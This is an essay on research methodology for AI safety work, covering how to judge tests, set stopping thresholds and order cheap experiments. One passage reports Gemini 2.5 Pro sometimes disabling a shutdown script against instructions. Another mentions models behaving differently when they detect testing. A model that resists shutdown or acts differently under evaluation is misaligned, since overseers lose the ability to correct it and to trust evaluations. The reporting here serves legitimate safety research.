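| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4 | 1.14 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Probability of H after a pass | 86% | 63% |
| Probability of H after a fail | 27% | 50% |

A pass on Test 1 raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or 86%. A fail lowers them to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of 27%.

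The first row of the table is the same for both tests, so a researcher who thinks only about H will see no reason to prefer either one. The tests differ only under R. On average, Test 1 moves the researcher's probability by 29 percentage points and Test 2 by 5. Matching the evidence from one pass on Test 1 would take more than ten independent passes on Test 2, and repeats of the same training run wouldn't be independent.

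These probabilities are the researcher's guesses, and a mentor may disagree with them. If the mentor thinks a merely cautious model would pass Test 1 with probability 0.4 rather than 0.2, a pass raises the probability of H to 75% and a fail lowers it to 33%. Test 1 is still much better. When a plausible change in the numbers would reverse the choice between two tests, the mentor and the researcher should probably discuss R further before running either test.

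Fudge, a biologist who gives Platt's paper to every new member of the lab, teaches a quick version that needs no numbers, in which the researcher asks whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction turned out false. After a fail on Test 2, H still has a 50% chance of being true.

### A test that can help must be able to hurt

Before running a test, the researcher can average the two probabilities they might end up with, weighting each by how likely it is. The average always equals the probability they have now. If E is a pass, then

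P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The overall chance of a pass on Test 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the researcher's average confidence after the test is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% = 60%, the same as before it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), and it is a case of the law of total expectation. So no test can be expected to raise the researcher's confidence, and if a pass would raise it, a fail must lower it.

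A mentor can use this to check an answer. Suppose the researcher says that a pass on Test 1 would raise their confidence to 86%, but that a fail would only lower it to 55%, because many things can go wrong. For those figures to average 60%, the chance of a pass would have to be 5/31, or about 16%. A researcher who expects to pass has contradicted themselves, either by overestimating how much a pass should raise their confidence or by underestimating how much a fail should lower it.

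Under this rule, a researcher who started at 95% for H should drop to 83% after a fail on Test 1, so it would be wrong to accuse them of ignoring the evidence just because they still believe H. A second failure of a different kind, or a failure on a more severe test, would change their mind, and they should be able to describe one.

Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite case with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Spee could see the problem because he was confessor to many of these women and came across every version of the argument. Someone who knew of only one case would have heard only one version, which might have sounded reasonable.

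A mentor who discusses an experiment only after the result hears what the researcher says about just one outcome. Before the run, the mentor can ask what the researcher would say about a pass and about a fail, and compare the answers.

### Stopping thresholds

A change of mind matters most if it changes what the researcher does. Suppose they would abandon the plan if the probability of H fell below 30%, a threshold that depends on the resources the remaining work needs and what it would be worth. A fail on Test 1 puts the probability at 27%, so they would stop. Neither result of Test 2 puts it below 50%, so they would continue regardless. Only Test 1 is therefore decisive for this researcher, even though Test 2 measures what the project is meant to improve.

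A stopping threshold is easier to keep to if it refers to something measurable, such as "If the model correctly answers fewer than 95% of the questions it now gets right, I will stop and redesign the training examples." The researcher also has to say how many questions they will use. Suppose the trained model would correctly answer 96% of such questions in the long run. It would still fall below the threshold by chance about 21% of the time with a sample of 100 questions, and about 5% of the time with a sample of 1,000.

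With only 100 questions, it would be sensible to set two thresholds, perhaps stopping below 90%, continuing above 97%, and testing more questions in between. The researcher should decide what a result in the middle range would mean before seeing it.

### Answers that commit the researcher to nothing

Some researchers name a result that is very unlikely to occur, such as "If confident false answers doubled to 60%, I'd give up." Suppose the chance of such a rise is 0.1% under the researcher's hypothesis, H, and 1% under the rival, R. If the rise doesn't happen, the probability of H goes only from 60% to 60.2%, because almost any hypothesis would have passed the test. A mentor can expose this by asking how likely the researcher thinks the bad result is. If the answer is "hardly at all", the mentor can ask for a result that is bad enough to matter and has perhaps a one-in-four chance of happening.

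Some researchers name a good threshold but move it after seeing the result. For example, the model answers 91% of the questions it used to get right, and the researcher decides that 90% was always good enough. Because of hindsight bias, they may honestly remember it that way. Moving a threshold isn't always wrong, since the researcher may learn that the original was stricter than the noise allows. A mentor or reviewer can ask whether they would have moved it for the same reason if the test had gone well.

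A researcher can also keep the threshold and change the measure. Suppose the researcher has five independent measures of honesty, each with the same chances of a pass as Test 1, and will announce a success if the model passes any of them. A merely cautious model then has a 67% chance of passing at least one, and an honest model is almost certain to, so the likelihood ratio of a success is only about 1.5. A success should raise the probability of H from 60% to 69%, whereas a pass on a single measure chosen in advance would raise it to 86%.

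The hardest answers to deal with are those that include an excuse for every failure. Platt tells a possibly apocryphal story about a chemistry professor who explained to a class why a bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that according to the table it was shorter, the professor replied that this was still easy to understand and gave a different reason.

In the running example, the researcher might say that a model has learned honesty if it keeps answering familiar questions, and also if it stops, because it has realised that it was only guessing. If the second claim is true, the original model should have been unsure about the questions that the trained one now refuses. The researcher can test this by asking the original model each of those questions ten times and checking whether its answers vary. If they agree to run this test and accept the result,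 the second claim becomes a testable hypothesis instead of a way to explain away an unwelcome result.

### When the test itself may be at fault

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave researchers a respectable reason to resist the question when he argued that they can't test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, the researcher has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as that the equipment works. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but logic doesn't identify which. In Test 1, the assumptions include that the training code has no bug, that the researcher correctly identified which questions the model knows, and that the program counts refusals correctly.

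Duhem's point applies even to one of the experiments Platt most admired. In 1957, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl investigated how double-stranded DNA copies itself. The two strands might separate and each acquire a new partner, the original pair might stay together while the cell built a new pair, or old and new material might be mixed along every strand. Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and measured the density of their DNA. After one generation, all of it had an intermediate density. After two, some was intermediate and some was light, as expected if the strands separate.

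Platt presents this as a clean exclusion, but Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, points out that Meselson and Stahl had to assume they were looking at single DNA molecules. An old heavy molecule stuck end to end to a new light one would also have had an intermediate density, so the two original strands might have stayed together. About five years passed before Meselson's student Ron Rolfe ruled this out by breaking the DNA into smaller pieces and finding the density unchanged. Meselson and Stahl were also badly wrong about the length of their molecules, probably because their needles had been shearing them, but luckily the error didn't affect the result.

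One reply to Duhem, set out by the philosopher Jon Dorling in 1979, is to give the auxiliary assumption a probability too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the researcher's program for counting refusals is broken in a way that makes any model fail Test 1. If the program works, the chances are as before. The probability of a fail is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 under H and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 under R. After a fail, the probability of H drops to 34%, rather than 27%, and the probability that the program is broken rises from 10% to 20%. So the researcher is right to suspect the program more, but must also be much less confident in H.

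The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that this approach does not solve Duhem's problem at all. Weber objects that it can make the same experiment conclusive for one person and not for another, depending on how much each trusted the auxiliary assumptions. The objection is fair, because a mentor who initially saw a 40% chance that the program was faulty would give H a 47% probability after the same failure. Weber prefers to ask which hypothesis explains the data without extra assumptions. In Meselson and Stahl's experiment, separating strands would produce the observed pattern, while molecules that stay together would produce it only if they also stuck end to end, which nobody had reason to expect.

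A mentor and a researcher who disagree about a counting program should check it. If the threshold for stopping is a 30% probability of H, a researcher at 34% should read fifty of the supposed refusals before either stopping or starting the full project. If the refusals are real, the probability falls to 27% for both of them, and they should stop.

Popper's answer to Duhem was similar. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. Popper accepted this defense of the theory because it led to a new prediction that could have failed, and he rejected defenses that led to no such prediction.

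Even with this rule, somebody has to decide which of a dozen auxiliary assumptions to check first. Duhem thought scientists settle such matters by "good sense" (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). This is close to what AI researchers mean by research taste, so asking what would change a researcher's mind can't replace taste entirely. The researcher can make the choice easier to judge by listing beforehand the two or three assumptions they trust least and how they would check each.

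### Protecting a young idea

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to hold on to an idea that has failed a test. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* summarises his view that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when something goes wrong. Every programme has results it can't explain, and Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with new programmes because scientists haven't had time to develop good auxiliary hypotheses for them. On this view, a mentor who demands a stopping threshold in the first month may end work on an idea that needed two years.

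This is a good argument against setting a threshold for the whole programme, but the mentor is usually asking about one plan. In the running example, the broader idea is that training can make language models honest about what they don't know. A fail on Test 1 is a reason to drop these 5,000 examples. The researcher can keep the broader idea and try examples that also include questions the model should answer.

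Lakatos thought this protection should be conditional. He judged a programme by whether its revisions led to new predictions and whether some of those came true. A programme is degenerating if each revision only explains away the last failure. In the example, the programme is doing well if the researcher adds familiar questions to the training data and correctly predicts that refusals on such questions will fall below 5%. If after four rounds every revision has only explained the previous disappointment and none has led to a correct prediction, the mentor has a case for ending the programme.

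But this standard has no deadline, so a patient researcher can always say that the successes are about to start. The threshold for moving on from the programme should therefore cover several attempts, such as three redesigned training sets.

### Does strong inference deserve its reputation?

Fifty years after Platt's paper appeared, Fudge counted more than 1,300 citations to it, many from psychology, ecology and marketing. The paper also attracted severe criticism. In *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) say that Platt never showed that successful sciences used his method more often than other sciences did. They also argue that more faithful histories of his examples don't support his account, and that he ignored important progress made by other methods.

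Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, concedes much of this but thinks both critics and admirers took the paper too seriously. Davis reads it as an inspirational tract rather than a formal method. That seems right, and if so, the history of molecular biology doesn't prove that asking The Question makes researchers more productive. The case for asking it before an experiment is more modest and rests on the two-test calculation, which doesn't depend on that history. A researcher who never thinks about R cannot tell that Test 1 is better than Test 2.

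O'Donohue and Buchanan also object that Platt neglected the work of formulating a problem. One of their examples, "What causes depression?", is too vague to have a set of clear alternative answers. "Is this model honest?" is vague in the same way. A researcher who can't say what result would change their mind about it may need a narrower question, and the mentor can help them find one, such as whether the model refuses questions it can answer.

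There is also some experimental evidence against strong inference. *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) reviews an experiment in which people who used strong tests were much less likely to discover or approximate the truth than people who ran simple tests of a single false hypothesis. One experiment can't settle how professional researchers should work, but it suggests that ruling out hypotheses isn't enough to find the right one, which a person may have to stumble on while testing something else.

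### When the true explanation isn't on the list

Early in a project, the true explanation is often one that nobody has thought of. Duhem saw this difficulty with light, which might be a stream of particles or a wave in some medium. Disproving one theory did not prove the other, because light might be something else. O'Donohue and Buchanan likewise argue against Platt that nobody can list every alternative hypothesis.

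In the running example, the model may have learned to say it doesn't know whenever a question mentions a recent date, rather than learning honesty or general caution. This could happen if many of the 5,000 examples mention recent dates. Confident false answers would then become rarer if the test questions on new subjects also mentioned recent dates. The model would also pass Test 1 if the questions it can answer are mostly about older events. The researcher would then assign H a probability of 86%, even though the model was only reacting to dates.

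Assuming that either H or R must be true simplified the arithmetic but made the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the researcher instead gives 45% to H, 30% to R and 25% to "something I haven't thought of", and guesses a 0.5 chance of a pass in that last case. After a pass on Test 1, H rises to 66% and R falls to 11%. The test still separates H from R as well as it did before, but the probability that both are wrong only falls from 25% to 23%.

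One reply, in *Philosophy of science*, is that science needs only to end up with a good hypothesis, not to list every possible one. Weber replies that background knowledge can shorten the list. Chemists in the 1950s knew enough about DNA to reject most conceivable ways of copying it, so an experiment that separated the three remaining candidates was very valuable. Researchers know far less about how training changes a language model, so they have less reason to trust that a list of two hypotheses is complete.

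A researcher in the first week of a project can reasonably answer, "I don't know yet what would change my mind." At that stage, they would do better to read a few hundred of the model's answers, where they might notice an odd pattern with dates, than to invent a threshold for a hypothesis they have only just thought of. The mentor can accept that they don't have a threshold yet and still ask them to set one by a certain date, which should be before the expensive training run.

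## Asking for the cheapest experiment that would settle the matter

A quick experiment may not settle anything. In the running example, the researcher could spend a day instructing the untrained model to say when it doesn't know an answer, and check whether it mainly declines questions it would have got wrong. Suppose the chance of that result is 0.6 if H (honesty about ignorance) is true and 0.5 if R (general caution) is. That result would raise the probability of H from 60% to 64%, and its absence would lower it to 55%, so the researcher would go ahead either way.

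In the full experiment, if the trained model fails Test 1 (whether it still answers the questions it knows), the probability of H drops to 27%, below the 30% at which the researcher would stop. But the experiment takes four weeks, three to write the 5,000 examples and one to train and test the model. A mentor who asks this question wants to know whether the researcher could learn enough to stop, or to continue with confidence, much sooner.

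### The most informative task first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends doing the parts of a project in order, starting with those that provide the most information per unit of time. Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part, as many people do, but often had to throw that work away after meeting a fundamental obstacle in the hard part. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a task can be hard only in the sense that it takes long. A tricky calculation that needs several days can wait if the researcher has done many like it, while a quick task of an unfamiliar kind should come early.

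Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that three weeks of work will produce a usable dataset. They could also spend a week on a trial, training the model on 100 hand-written examples, and they give the trial a 50% chance of passing. Assume for now that both must succeed and that a failure of either would end the plan. The expected time spent on these two tasks is

- trial first: 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 weeks
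- dataset first: 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 weeks.

If both succeed, the researcher spends four weeks in either order, so the choice of order saves time only when something fails. De Reyck and Leus (2008) note in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* that project plans typically cover only the scenario in which the project succeeds, so planners tend to overlook this saving.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let each task take time T and succeed with probability p, and suppose the researcher finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. Of two neighbouring tasks, A should come before B if

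T_A + p_A × T_B < T_B + p_B × T_A,

which rearranges to

(1 − p_A) / T_A > (1 − p_B) / T_B.

So the task with the larger chance of failure per unit of time goes first. In the example, that chance is 0.5 per week for the trial and 0.033 for the dataset.

The rule also works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the tasks before them, and the tasks after them begin only if both succeed, which is equally likely in either order. The researcher can therefore keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, saving time with each swap, until the list runs from the largest (1 − p)/T to the smallest. This means that sorting the list is enough, although Steinhardt thought the method would require comparing every possible order, which for ten tasks means 3.6 million. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) credits the sorting result to a 1972 paper by Butterworth.

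All these probabilities are guesses, as Steinhardt admits about the numbers in the essay. But the order often doesn't depend much on them. The researcher in the example should build the dataset first only if the trial has more than about a 97% chance of passing.

### When failures show up early

Steinhardt's second method drops the assumption that a failure becomes apparent only at the end. It treats failure as equally likely to appear at any moment while the task is still going well, which gives each task a failure rate of

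λ = ln(1/p) / T.

The researcher then does the task with the highest rate first.

The two methods can put tasks in different orders. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because if it fails, the hard task is unnecessary. Doing the hard task first saves only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. But Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* calculates failure rates of 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the second method puts the hard task first.

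The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how long a task runs before it fails. If failures can appear at any time, the researcher will spend about 2.6 hours on the hard task on average, not four. Dividing its 60% chance of failure by 2.6 hours gives 0.23, which is the failure rate. Both methods therefore divide the chance of failure by the time the researcher expects to spend on the task. Order matters little here because the better order saves six minutes under the first assumption and less than two under the second.

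A useful question is how soon a problem would become visible. The Commoncog post, whose career advice its author has since withdrawn, estimates the time needed to discover a blocker instead of the time needed to finish. If a dataset would take three weeks to build, but three days of writing examples would show whether good ones are possible, it is a better early task than the three-week estimate suggests.

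Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finishing a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and Steinhardt mentions that other changes contributed, so the arithmetic is a better reason to use the rule.

### Where the ordering rule breaks down

The rule assumes that success on one task doesn't change the chances of success on the others. Suppose the researcher has three one-week tasks. Two are trials of the same 100 examples on two very similar models, each with a 50% chance of passing, and the third is a check on the scoring method, with a 70% chance. If the two trials always give the same result, the second can't fail once the first has passed. The rule would still put both trials first, for an expected total of two weeks. The researcher should instead check the scoring method between the trials, which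 lowers the expected total to 1.85 weeks.

With two tasks, the rule gives the right order even if the outcomes are related, because the second task's chance of success doesn't affect how long the researcher expects to spend. With many related tasks, finding the best order is NP-complete, according to Ünlüyurt, which means computer scientists regard it as hard. The same is true if some tasks have to wait for others in complicated ways. But a researcher with five tasks can have a computer compare all 120 orders.

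Another assumption is that every task must succeed. Often the researcher has several ways of doing the same thing and needs only one to work. In *Project Scheduling with Modular Project Completion on a Bottleneck Resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues describe research projects made of modules, each of which succeeds if at least one of its activities does. Within a module, such as three ways to write the training examples, the researcher should start with the option that has the largest chance of success per unit of time, p/T.

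Finally, Steinhardt suggests looking for a way to learn, with little work, whether a task is feasible before completing it, which researchers call "de-risking". This is possible even when tasks seem to have a fixed order, such as preparing a dataset and then training a model on it. The researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before preparing the whole dataset. Steinhardt recommends de-risking every part of a project, as far as possible, before carrying out any part in full.

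### How to find out fastest that a plan is doomed

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests supposing that a research direction is doomed and asking how one could discover that as fast as possible. This wording may help a researcher who is attached to a plan, because they have to imagine the plan failing and say why.

In the running example, one reason would be that the model has no internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Training could then hardly teach it to flag the ones it can't answer. The researcher can test this in a day, without training anything, by asking the model 300 questions ten times each. If its answers vary no more on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right, there is probably little signal for training to use.

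Suppose the chance of passing this test is 0.95 if H is true and 0.6 if R is. A pass raises the probability of H to 70%, and a fail lowers it to 16%. The researcher would stop after a fail, which would take one day instead of four weeks. The test is decisive because a fail is very unlikely if H is true, even though a pass proves little. The ordering rule also puts this test before the one-week trial, because it has a 19% chance of failing and takes only a day.

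Other cheap tests replace an expensive part of the experiment with something quicker.

| Cheap test | In the running example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Read existing data | Read 200 of the model's confident false answers | They show the model's present errors, not what training would do |
| Prompt instead of training | Instruct the model to admit ignorance | Training may teach what an instruction can't |
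| Use less data | Train on 100 hand-written examples | 100 may be too few to teach anything |
| Use a smaller model | Train a model one-tenth the size | It may know less about its own ignorance |

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) puts such tests in order for research on language models. The researcher starts with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then adds a few worked examples to the prompt, then as many as will fit. Next, the researcher generates many answers and uses a program to pick the best. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, comes after that, and reinforcement learning is generally a last resort. Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks, based on experience rather than measurement, that choosing the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time.

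Perez also suggests cutting a test set to 1,000 questions or even 300, but no lower if the researcher wants a clean result. With 300 questions, a measured rate of 15% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so 300 questions are enough to distinguish 15% from 30%, but not from 18%.

Sometimes the cheap tests are enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this was real misalignment. Studying the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so they read its written reasoning, in which it seemed confused about how to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They then stated in the prompt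 that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. A model determined to avoid shutdown would probably have resisted at least sometimes, so the result favours confusion, and the team stopped there.

Steinhardt also recommends measuring a ceiling and a baseline. A ceiling is an upper limit on performance, which the researcher can find by cheating on one part of the system. In the example, they could replace every answer they know to be false with "I don't know" and ask whether users would find the resulting model useful. A baseline is what a simple method already achieves. If adding one sentence to the prompt lowers the rate of confident false answers from 30% to 16% without causing needless refusals, a training run that aims for 15% would improve on it by only one percentage point.

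### How cheap tests kill good ideas

The main objection to this approach is that a cheap test can fail when the idea is right. So far, a failure in the 100-example trial has ended the plan. But suppose the plan passes the trial 70% of the time when H is true and 20% of the time when H is false. Out of 100 plans like this one, H is true in 60, and 18 of those fail the trial. H is false in the other 40, and 32 of those fail. So after a failure, the probability that H is true is 18 out of 50, or 36%.

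This is still above the researcher's stopping threshold of 30%, so a fail wouldn't be enough to make them stop. If they intend to build the dataset whatever the trial shows, the trial just adds a week. If they do stop after a fail, they will abandon 30% of their true ideas. The trial is better at supporting H than at ruling it out: a pass raises the probability of H to 84%, almost as high as the 86% after a pass on the full experiment.

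The researcher could make the trial more sensitive. If it passed 90% of true effects and still only 20% of false ones, a fail would lower H to 16%. They could also run a second trial with different examples after a fail. If the two trials are independent, two fails lower H to 17%. Stopping only after two fails would abandon 9% of true effects instead of 30%, but let through 36% of false ones instead of 20%. Repeating the trial with the same 100 examples would help much less, because a flaw in the examples would spoil both attempts.

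Cheap tests wrongly reject fewer good plans when the hypothesis is unlikely to begin with. If the researcher had given H only a 10% chance at the start, a fail on the original trial would lower it to 4%, so only 3 of every 75 failed plans would have been good.

Quick work also tends to contain more mistakes. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez recommend testing an idea in a notebook, a document in which a researcher can run pieces of code one at a time, and building a properly engineered project only once the idea looks feasible. Perez tested one method of getting past models' safety training in about 50 lines of code. But Hughes and Perez warn that notebooks are notorious for bugs, such as those caused by running the pieces out of order, and that rewriting the code properly often reveals them. A researcher who gives up after a failed notebook test never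 rewrites the code, so a bug that hid a true effect will probably go unnoticed.

Some good ideas can't be tested quickly. In an interview on choosing projects, Perez called it a red flag if the first experiment takes at least a month. He allowed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have been worth an exception, though the first experiment plausibly took a competent team many months. A critic commenting on the interview thought that starting from what seems quick and easy leads to mediocre projects that somebody else would probably have done anyway. Perez attributed part of the disagreement to whether safety research is mainly short of ideas or of people to carry them out. A mentor can reasonably ask for a quick test without treating the lack of one as a reason to reject the plan.

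### An approach failing and one version of it failing

After a failed trial, the researcher may conclude that training on examples of ignorance doesn't work. Steinhardt thinks this kind of conclusion is usually far too broad, because the researcher has tried only one version of the approach, perhaps 0.1% of the possible versions. If an approach has three steps and each can be done in ten ways, there are 1,000 combinations, and the researcher may see no sign of success until all three steps are right.

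For this reason, Steinhardt always asks why something failed. If the model declined everything because all 100 examples ended in "I don't know", the researcher can add examples with confident correct answers. If it failed because it has no internal sign of what it knows, every version that relies on such a sign will fail too, so the researcher can rule out hundreds of combinations at once. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches to a problem before realizing they all failed for the same reason, which he could have found in the data from the first couple of weeks.

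Finding the cause can take a long time, and a version of the ordering rule helps here too. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows that when a system has failed because of exactly one faulty component, the strategy with the lowest average cost is to check components in order of their cost divided by their probability of being at fault, starting with the smallest. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that bad examples spoiled the trial, which would take two days to check, and a 30% chance that the program for counting refusals did, which would take half a day. They should check the program first, even though the examples are more likely to be the cause. The rule helps decide which auxiliary assumption to check first, a choice Duhem left to good sense.

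A researcher may also be right to return to an abandoned approach. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a person who can work on existing approaches or spend resources to think of new ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard. If the person knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If they don't know, the best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

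A failure on the second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard. That makes a third approach look less promising, and it means the first may have failed only because it needed more time. The change in belief can be tiny, though. In one of Wu's illustrations, the probability that the first approach is valid rises only from 20.1% to 20.8% after the same amount of failed effort on the second. This doesn't justify reviving every old project, but it is a good reason to keep notes on why each one stopped.

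### Effects that appear only at scale

Small trials are particularly tricky in AI research because large models can do things that small ones can't. Wu gives the example of a researcher who wants an AI model to have some new property but doesn't know at what scale it would appear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises against exploring very small language models such as GPT-2 Small without a convincing reason, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced models.

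In the running example, suppose the researcher runs the trial on a small model and thinks there is an even chance that the effect, if real, appears only in larger ones. If it does appear only in larger models, the trial would pass just 20% of the time, the same as if H were false. The chance of a pass if H is true therefore falls from 70% to 45%. A fail then lowers the probability of H only from 60% to 51%, which gives the researcher almost no reason to stop.

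The researcher can reduce this problem by running the trial on models of two or three sizes. If the effect is absent in the smallest model, faint in the next and clearer in the third, the failure on the smallest matters much less. If there is no trend, the case for a larger run is weaker, although the effect could still appear suddenly at a larger size.

They can also check whether the trial can detect anything. For instance, they could use 100 examples to teach the small model a simple habit that training is known to produce, such as refusing questions about one named topic. If the model doesn't learn this habit, its failure to learn honesty is almost no evidence about H. One rule of thumb for fine-tuning is to try at least 1,000 examples before giving up, ten times as many as in this trial.

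Negative results can also go out of date. In the interview, Perez encouraged researchers to experiment whenever a clearly more capable generation of models appears, because so much about it is unexplored. An idea that failed on last year's small model may be worth another afternoon of testing on a newer one.

### When a cheap fail should stop the plan

A failed test should stop the plan if the test would very probably have passed had the idea been right. In the example, 80% of false effects fail the trial, so a fail lowers the probability of H below 30% only if more than about 77% of true effects pass. The researcher should estimate the pass rate for true effects before running the trial.

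A failed test also justifies stopping if the researcher understands why it failed and the full experiment would fail for the same reason. Steinhardt argues that losing enthusiasm after a few disappointing attempts doesn't rule an idea out, but is a good reason to look for an argument that the idea can't work. Steinhardt suggests that a researcher who tries hard and can't find one may even end up more optimistic about the idea.

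The researcher should not stop merely because a trial failed if a bug, a poor set of examples or a small model could easily explain the failure. At 36%, they might spend half a day checking the counting program and then a week on a second trial. They also needn't agonize over a failed trial if the full experiment takes little more time. When a full run takes a night, starting it is usually quicker than arguing about what the trial meant.

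Someone still has to limit these reprieves. The Google DeepMind team aims to get good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops it if nothing promising has appeared. Anyone who finds nothing in a fixed period of exploration may extend it once, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes an exception for people with unusually good access and taste, such as Jack Lindsey's team, which can study new frontier models before almost anyone else. One project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before finding something interesting.

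How low the probability of H must fall before the researcher stops also depends on what else they could be doing. Perez finds that people in the middle of a project tend to ask whether more work on it would be useful, and the answer is nearly always yes. Comparing the project with a specific alternative is more helpful. A researcher who puts H at 36% may reasonably run a second trial if they have no other good idea, but should probably switch if they have a better project waiting.

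## Asking what the plan contributes if it succeeds

A researcher choosing between a struggling project and a new one needs to know what each would be worth if it worked. A mentor can help by assuming that the plan succeeds completely and asking who would do what differently as a result. In this case, that means assuming that H is true, the trained model really has learned to admit ignorance, and the evidence convinces everyone who reads it.

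Akash, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks AI safety researchers to imagine that their entire research programme succeeds, and then asks, "What happens next?" Akash looks for signs that the person has thought seriously about how success would lead to AI that does what people want, and doesn't expect a right answer. Akash has four standard questions and would probably keep this one if limited to one.

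A narrower version of this question covers a single project. The researcher imagines the best case, a strong and unexpected finding, and names somebody who should act on it, such as a regulator or an AI company. An idea on an important topic can still fail this test if nobody needs the particular answer it would give.

Olah passes on a third version from Rachel Prudden, which is to imagine that another group has published the paper and ask whether you would be excited to read it. This removes the researcher's stake in the work, such as the publication they need or the months they have spent. It takes ten seconds, and Olah thinks it is a pretty good heuristic. But people get excited about elegant papers that nobody will use, and a dull replication can change what a company does, so the question is a poor substitute for naming someone who would act on the result.

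### Telling a weak link from a technical weakness

In the running example, R (general caution) is a technical weakness that a better test can address. But if no developer would use the training even with H established, a better test won't help, and time spent on sample sizes is wasted. By assuming the plan succeeds, the mentor sets the technical problems aside for a moment and finds out whether a better test would be enough to fix the plan.

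The mentor should grant H itself, and not just a fall in confident false answers to 15%, which R could also produce.

What remains is the theory of change, the chain of steps from the result to a benefit. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* describes a common mistake, which is to assume that the benefit will follow on its own once the research is finished. Here is a chain for the running example, with invented probabilities:

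| Link | Chance, if the earlier links hold |
|---|---|
| The training teaches the model to admit ignorance (H) | 60% |
| It also works on the larger models that developers release | 70% |
| A developer hears of the result and adopts the training | 20% |
| Users are better off, and don't just switch to a model that sounds surer of itself | 80% |

The whole chain has a probability of about 7%, which would rise to only 11% even if H were certain. If the researcher improved the training examples enough to raise the first link to 90%, the total would rise to 10%. Most researchers would rather do this work, but finding a developer willing to try the method would help more, because it would raise the third link to 60% and the total to 20%.

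Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, provides an example of a weak link between a project's success and its usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that when researchers already knew roughly which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate in a model, simple techniques worked better than a more elaborate one. A project to improve the elaborate technique could have met its own goals and still given those researchers no reason to switch to it.

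Nanda now works backwards from the goal. In an example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team wants to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, so their nearer goal is for models not to act on this awareness. They then pick a task they can measure today that tracks progress towards the nearer goal.

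### What a test is worth to someone with a decision to make

Suppose the researcher finds a developer that is considering the training. In some unit of benefit, the developer gains 10 by adopting it if H is true, loses 8 if R is true, and gets 0 by declining. With H at 60%, adopting is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

on average, so the developer adopts. It would do so at any probability above 8/18, or 44%.

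In the next case, the developer waits for Test 1, which checks whether the model still answers the questions it knows. The probabilities are the same as before.

| | Test 1 passes | Test 1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 56% | 44% |
| Probability of H afterwards | 86% | 27% |
| Expected gain from adopting | 7.43 | −3.09 |
| Best choice | Adopt | Decline |
| Expected gain from the best choice | 7.43 | 0 |

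The developer can now expect 0.56 × 7.43 + 0.44 × 0 = 4.16, which is 1.36 more than before. That difference is the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if it can wait for an experiment's result. In general,

value of a test = expected gain from the best choice after seeing the result − expected gain from the best choice now.

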